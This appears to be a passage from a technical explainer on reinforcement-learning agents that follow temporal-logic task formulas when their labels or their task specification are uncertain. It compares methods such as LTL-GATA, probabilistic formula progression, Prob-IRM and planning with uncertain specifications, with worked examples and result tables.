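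Labelling errors are often not independent. A detector that mistakes an orange square for a red one may do so every time. The robot is then likely to fail on routes with orange squares, while other routes are unaffected.

Detections of rare events are also less reliable than a sensor's accuracy suggests. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* gives the example of an office grid with 108 squares, two of which have coffee. The coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not coffee is present. In 10,800 readings spread evenly over the grid, it would correctly detect coffee 198 times and falsely report it 106 times. When the sensor reports coffee, the probability that coffee is present is therefore only 65%.

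### Progressing through the agent's picture of the world

One remedy is to combine observations into an estimate of the world's state and take the labels from that estimate. In *Learning to Follow Instructions in Text-Based Games*, Tuli, Li and colleagues (2022) did this for cooking games in which the agent reads descriptions and chooses text commands. They built on GATA, an agent that maintains a "belief graph" of facts such as "the player has the carrot".

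GATA largely ignored its instructions. It opened the cookbook in at most 15% of test games, and removing the instructions from the text hardly changed its scores. Tuli and colleagues' version, LTL-GATA, translates the instructions into formulas. The first formula is X cookbook-is-examined, and a recipe becomes a conjunction such as F has-potato ∧ F potato-is-fried ∧ F meal-is-eaten. After every command, the program updates the graph, reads the label from it and progresses the formula. The agent chooses its next command from the text, the graph and the residual formula.

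LTL-GATA outperformed GATA at every level of difficulty, although by less when the agent also had to find the kitchen. Without progression, it scored below GATA, even though it still had the belief graph, which records much of what the agent has done. This comparison is close to the experiment missing from the LTL2Action results, in which an agent would receive the original formula and a separate record of its progress. The lower scores suggest that the shorter formula itself helps, although the agent may have failed to learn how to use the graph.

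LTL-GATA receives extra rewards for satisfying its formulas, and its episode ends if it violates one. Removing both features reduced its performance to GATA's level because the agent no longer had an incentive to open the cookbook.

The graph must also be able to represent the relevant facts. According to *Supplementary Material to Learning to Follow Instructions in Text-Based Games* (2022), GATA's original training data gave it no way to record that the agent had examined the cookbook, so the first formula could never have become true. Tuli and colleagues added this fact to the data and retrained the graph component.

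Despite its name, the belief graph contains a single best guess, so a wrong entry can still cause a permanent error in the formula. The games rarely tested this because their text reveals the relevant facts and the graph was highly accurate.

### Keeping a probability for each residual formula

Another approach is to keep several residual formulas at once. De Leng and Heintz's *Partial-State Progression for Stream Reasoning with Metric Temporal Logic* extends progression to observations with missing information, using a temporal logic with time limits. Their later paper, *Approximate Stream Reasoning with Metric Temporal Logic Under Uncertainty* (2019), tracks every hypothesis consistent with the observations and can trade some precision for speed.

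Hatanaka, Yamashina and Matsubara (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning of Action and Query Policies with LTL Instructions*, gave each residual formula a probability. After an observation, the new probability of a formula ψ′ is

b′(ψ′) = Σ P(σ) · b(ψ)

where b(ψ) is the old probability of ψ, P(σ) is the probability of label σ given the observation, and the sum covers every pair of σ and ψ for which prog(σ, ψ) = ψ′.

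For the robot's task, suppose the detector first reports red with 65% confidence, then blue with 10%, then green with 90%. The alternative each time is the empty label.

| Observation | T | F g | true | false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {r} 0.65, ∅ 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| {b} 0.1, ∅ 0.9 | 0.315 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.035 |
| {g} 0.9, ∅ 0.1 | 0.315 | 0.065 | 0.585 | 0.035 |

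In the second update, blue has no effect on F g but turns T into false, which moves a probability of 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.035 to "false". In the third, green completes F g, which moves 0.65 × 0.9 = 0.585 to "true". A program that always accepted the most likely label would now declare success, but the robot has a 58.5% chance of having finished, so it may be worth visiting another red square and then green again.

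Hatanaka and colleagues encode the formulas and their probabilities with a graph network. A second policy decides at each step whether to consult the detector, because unnecessary readings can introduce errors. In a grid world and a simulated pipe inspection, their agent did better than one that ignored the uncertainty. When the agent skips a reading, the program treats the label as empty. This would be unsafe for a prohibition such as G ¬b, because the robot could cross blue without changing its formula.

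### When the probabilities mislead

The update treats every reading as a new chance for the event to have happened. If the robot stays on the same square and the detector keeps reporting red with 65% confidence, the probability it assigns to F g rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96. But the square's color is fixed, so waiting there doesn't make it more likely to be red.

The update also can't use later evidence to correct an earlier reading. In the office example, suppose the coffee sensor fires once, then reports nothing on the same square. If its errors are independent, the two readings cancel out, and the probability of coffee should return to 2 in 108, or about 2%. The update leaves it at 65%, because no label can turn the residual formula for "coffee collected" back into the original task.

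*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how treating repeated guesses about the same label as independent can distort behaviour. In one environment, a robot has to dig up gold and deliver it, but can't reliably tell gold from a worthless mineral. If a square has a 30% chance of containing gold, digging there twice raises the estimated chance of having found some to 51%, and digging ten times raises it to 97%. Agents trained with this update dug repeatedly in the same place. In a kitchen-cleaning task, they often waited in the hall while the estimated probability that the kitchen was clean rose.

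In a driving task, agents that used only the most likely label at each step often ran red lights by reversing through junctions. The camera faces forward, so a reversing car can't see the traffic light.

Li and colleagues' best method trains a neural network to estimate the reward machine's current state from the whole history, so the network can learn which readings depend on each other. In all four environments, the method performed nearly as well as an agent given the true labels. The network learned from 2,000 episodes per environment, with the correct machine states supplied. It also works for only one reward machine, a serious drawback for an agent that receives new formulas.

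In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, the simple update did little harm in practice. The paper's method, Prob-IRM, learns the reward machine from noisy labels and gives the agent a probability for each machine state. In the main experiments, only the sensors for the first required events were noisy, and a detection was correct with probability 0.8, 0.9 or 1. Prob-IRM usually matched an agent with a correct, handwritten machine, while a method that ignored noise got much worse as noise increased. Li and colleagues' environments offered more opportunities to raise the probabilities by waiting or repeating an action, which may explain the difference.

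Long tasks remained difficult. With 80% confidence, Prob-IRM learned to visit up to three places in order, but had difficulty with four and mostly failed with five. If each required detection is correct with probability 0.8, all five are correct only 33% of the time, so the method has few correctly labelled successes to learn from.

Using a fixed cut-off instead of probabilities was fragile. At 80% confidence, accepting every detection above 0.7 worked well, but a cut-off of 0.9 rejected every detection, so the agent learned nothing.

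### Learning the labels from success and failure

A detector usually learns from examples that people have labelled. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* instead trains the detector using only the task formulas and rewards. The method combines LTL2Action with neural reward machines, which can process uncertain labels.

A neural network takes an image of the environment and outputs a probability for each proposition. The agent progresses its formula through the most likely proposition and acts as in LTL2Action. To train the network, the program converts each training formula into an automaton and runs the predicted probabilities through it to get a predicted reward for every step. It then adjusts the network to bring these predictions closer to the actual rewards.

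A single task may not provide enough information to train a detector that labels propositions correctly. If the only task is F r ∧ F g, a detector that swaps red and green everywhere still predicts every reward correctly. It would predict some rewards incorrectly on a task that requires red before green. The method therefore trains one detector on 10,000 formulas. The method also assumes that exactly one proposition is true at each step.

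The experiments used a Minecraft-like grid and FlatWorld, a plane with coloured zones and continuous movement. The table shows the share of tasks completed minus the share violated:

| Tasks | Learned labels | True labels | Network of Kuo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, several sequences | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.951 |
| Grid, longer sequences than in training | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.430 |
| Grid, avoidance | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.031 |
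| Grid, longer avoidance tasks than in training | 0.767 | 0.745 | −0.016 |
| FlatWorld, several sequences | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.903 |
| FlatWorld, more sequences than in training | 0.930 | 0.983 | 0.138 |
| FlatWorld, avoidance | −0.008 | 0.002 | −0.012 |

On the grid, learning the labels barely reduced performance, and the detector became reliable within the first 5% of training. The largest gap was on FlatWorld tasks with more sequences than in training, where the score fell from 0.983 with true labels to 0.930 with learned ones. The FlatWorld avoidance tasks are little help in judging the learned labels, because even the agent with true labels failed to learn those tasks.

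In FlatWorld, the scores were high even though the detector was only a little over 95% accurate, probably because most of its errors occurred near the edges of zones, where the agent can get a correct reading by moving further in. Randomly scattered errors at the same rate would be much more damaging. The images were free of noise, and every proposition depended only on the agent's location, so the experiments don't show whether the method can learn less visible facts. The method also needs correct rewards during training, so someone or something must still judge whether the agent has completed each task.

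### When the task itself is uncertain

Correct labels don't help if the formula is wrong. Tuli and colleagues tested whether GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could translate game instructions into LTL. Given six examples, its largest version translated 93.2% of 234 test cases exactly, while a smaller version got none right. Some instructions, like the robot's, have several reasonable translations.

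In planning with uncertain specifications (PUnS), Shah and colleagues give each candidate formula a probability and progress all the formulas through the same label. The agent's memory is the list of residual formulas. Unlike in the method of Hatanaka and colleagues, the probabilities stay fixed during an episode, because labels describe the robot's surroundings and contain no information about what the user meant.

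One of their examples has two candidates, which in the robot's colours are:

- with probability 0.3, G ¬b ∧ F g ∧ (¬g U r), meaning never touch blue, and visit red and then green
- with probability 0.7, G ¬b ∧ F g, meaning never touch blue, and visit green

If a satisfied formula counts as 1 and a violated one as −1, going straight to green earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. Visiting red first satisfies both formulas and earns 1, while touching blue violates both and earns −1. The robot should therefore visit red first, even though the user probably doesn't require it.

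When no behaviour satisfies every candidate, the choice depends on what the agent tries to maximise. Shah and colleagues offer four criteria:

| Criterion | What the agent tries to satisfy |
|---|---|
| Most likely | only the formula with the highest probability |
| Maximum coverage | as many formulas as possible, whatever their probabilities |
| Minimum regret | all formulas, weighted by probability |
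| Chance constrained | the most probable formulas, weighted by probability, after dropping unlikely ones up to a chosen risk level |

Suppose two formulas with probabilities 0.05 and 0.15 forbid visiting a place, and a third with probability 0.8 requires it. Under maximum coverage, the agent avoids the place because that satisfies two of the three formulas. Under minimum regret, it visits the place because the third formula is more probable than the other two combined. Maximum coverage makes sense if each formula comes from a different expert whose wishes count equally, while minimum regret is better if the probabilities measure uncertainty about a single user's intentions.

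Shah and colleagues tested three of the criteria on a robot that sets a dinner table with eight objects. Three of these form a stack, so the robot has to place them in a particular order. An earlier method had inferred 25 candidate formulas from 30 human demonstrations. The correct formula was among them, but only the fourth most likely. The table gives results from 20,000 simulated runs for each criterion:

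| Criterion | Formulas used | Combinations of residual formulas | Ordering violations | Different orders used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, 10% risk | 4 | 449 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, 30% risk | 3 | 353 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The most likely formula lacked one of the ordering requirements, so the robot violated that requirement in about half the runs when it used only this formula. Using three formulas removed almost all of these violations. Using all 25 was slightly safer, but it required many more combinations and made the robot less flexible, because the robot also followed orderings that the true task didn't require. In the worst case, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of candidate formulas.

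These results depend on at least one of the 25 formulas including the missing requirement. If none had, no criterion would have given the robot an incentive to satisfy it.
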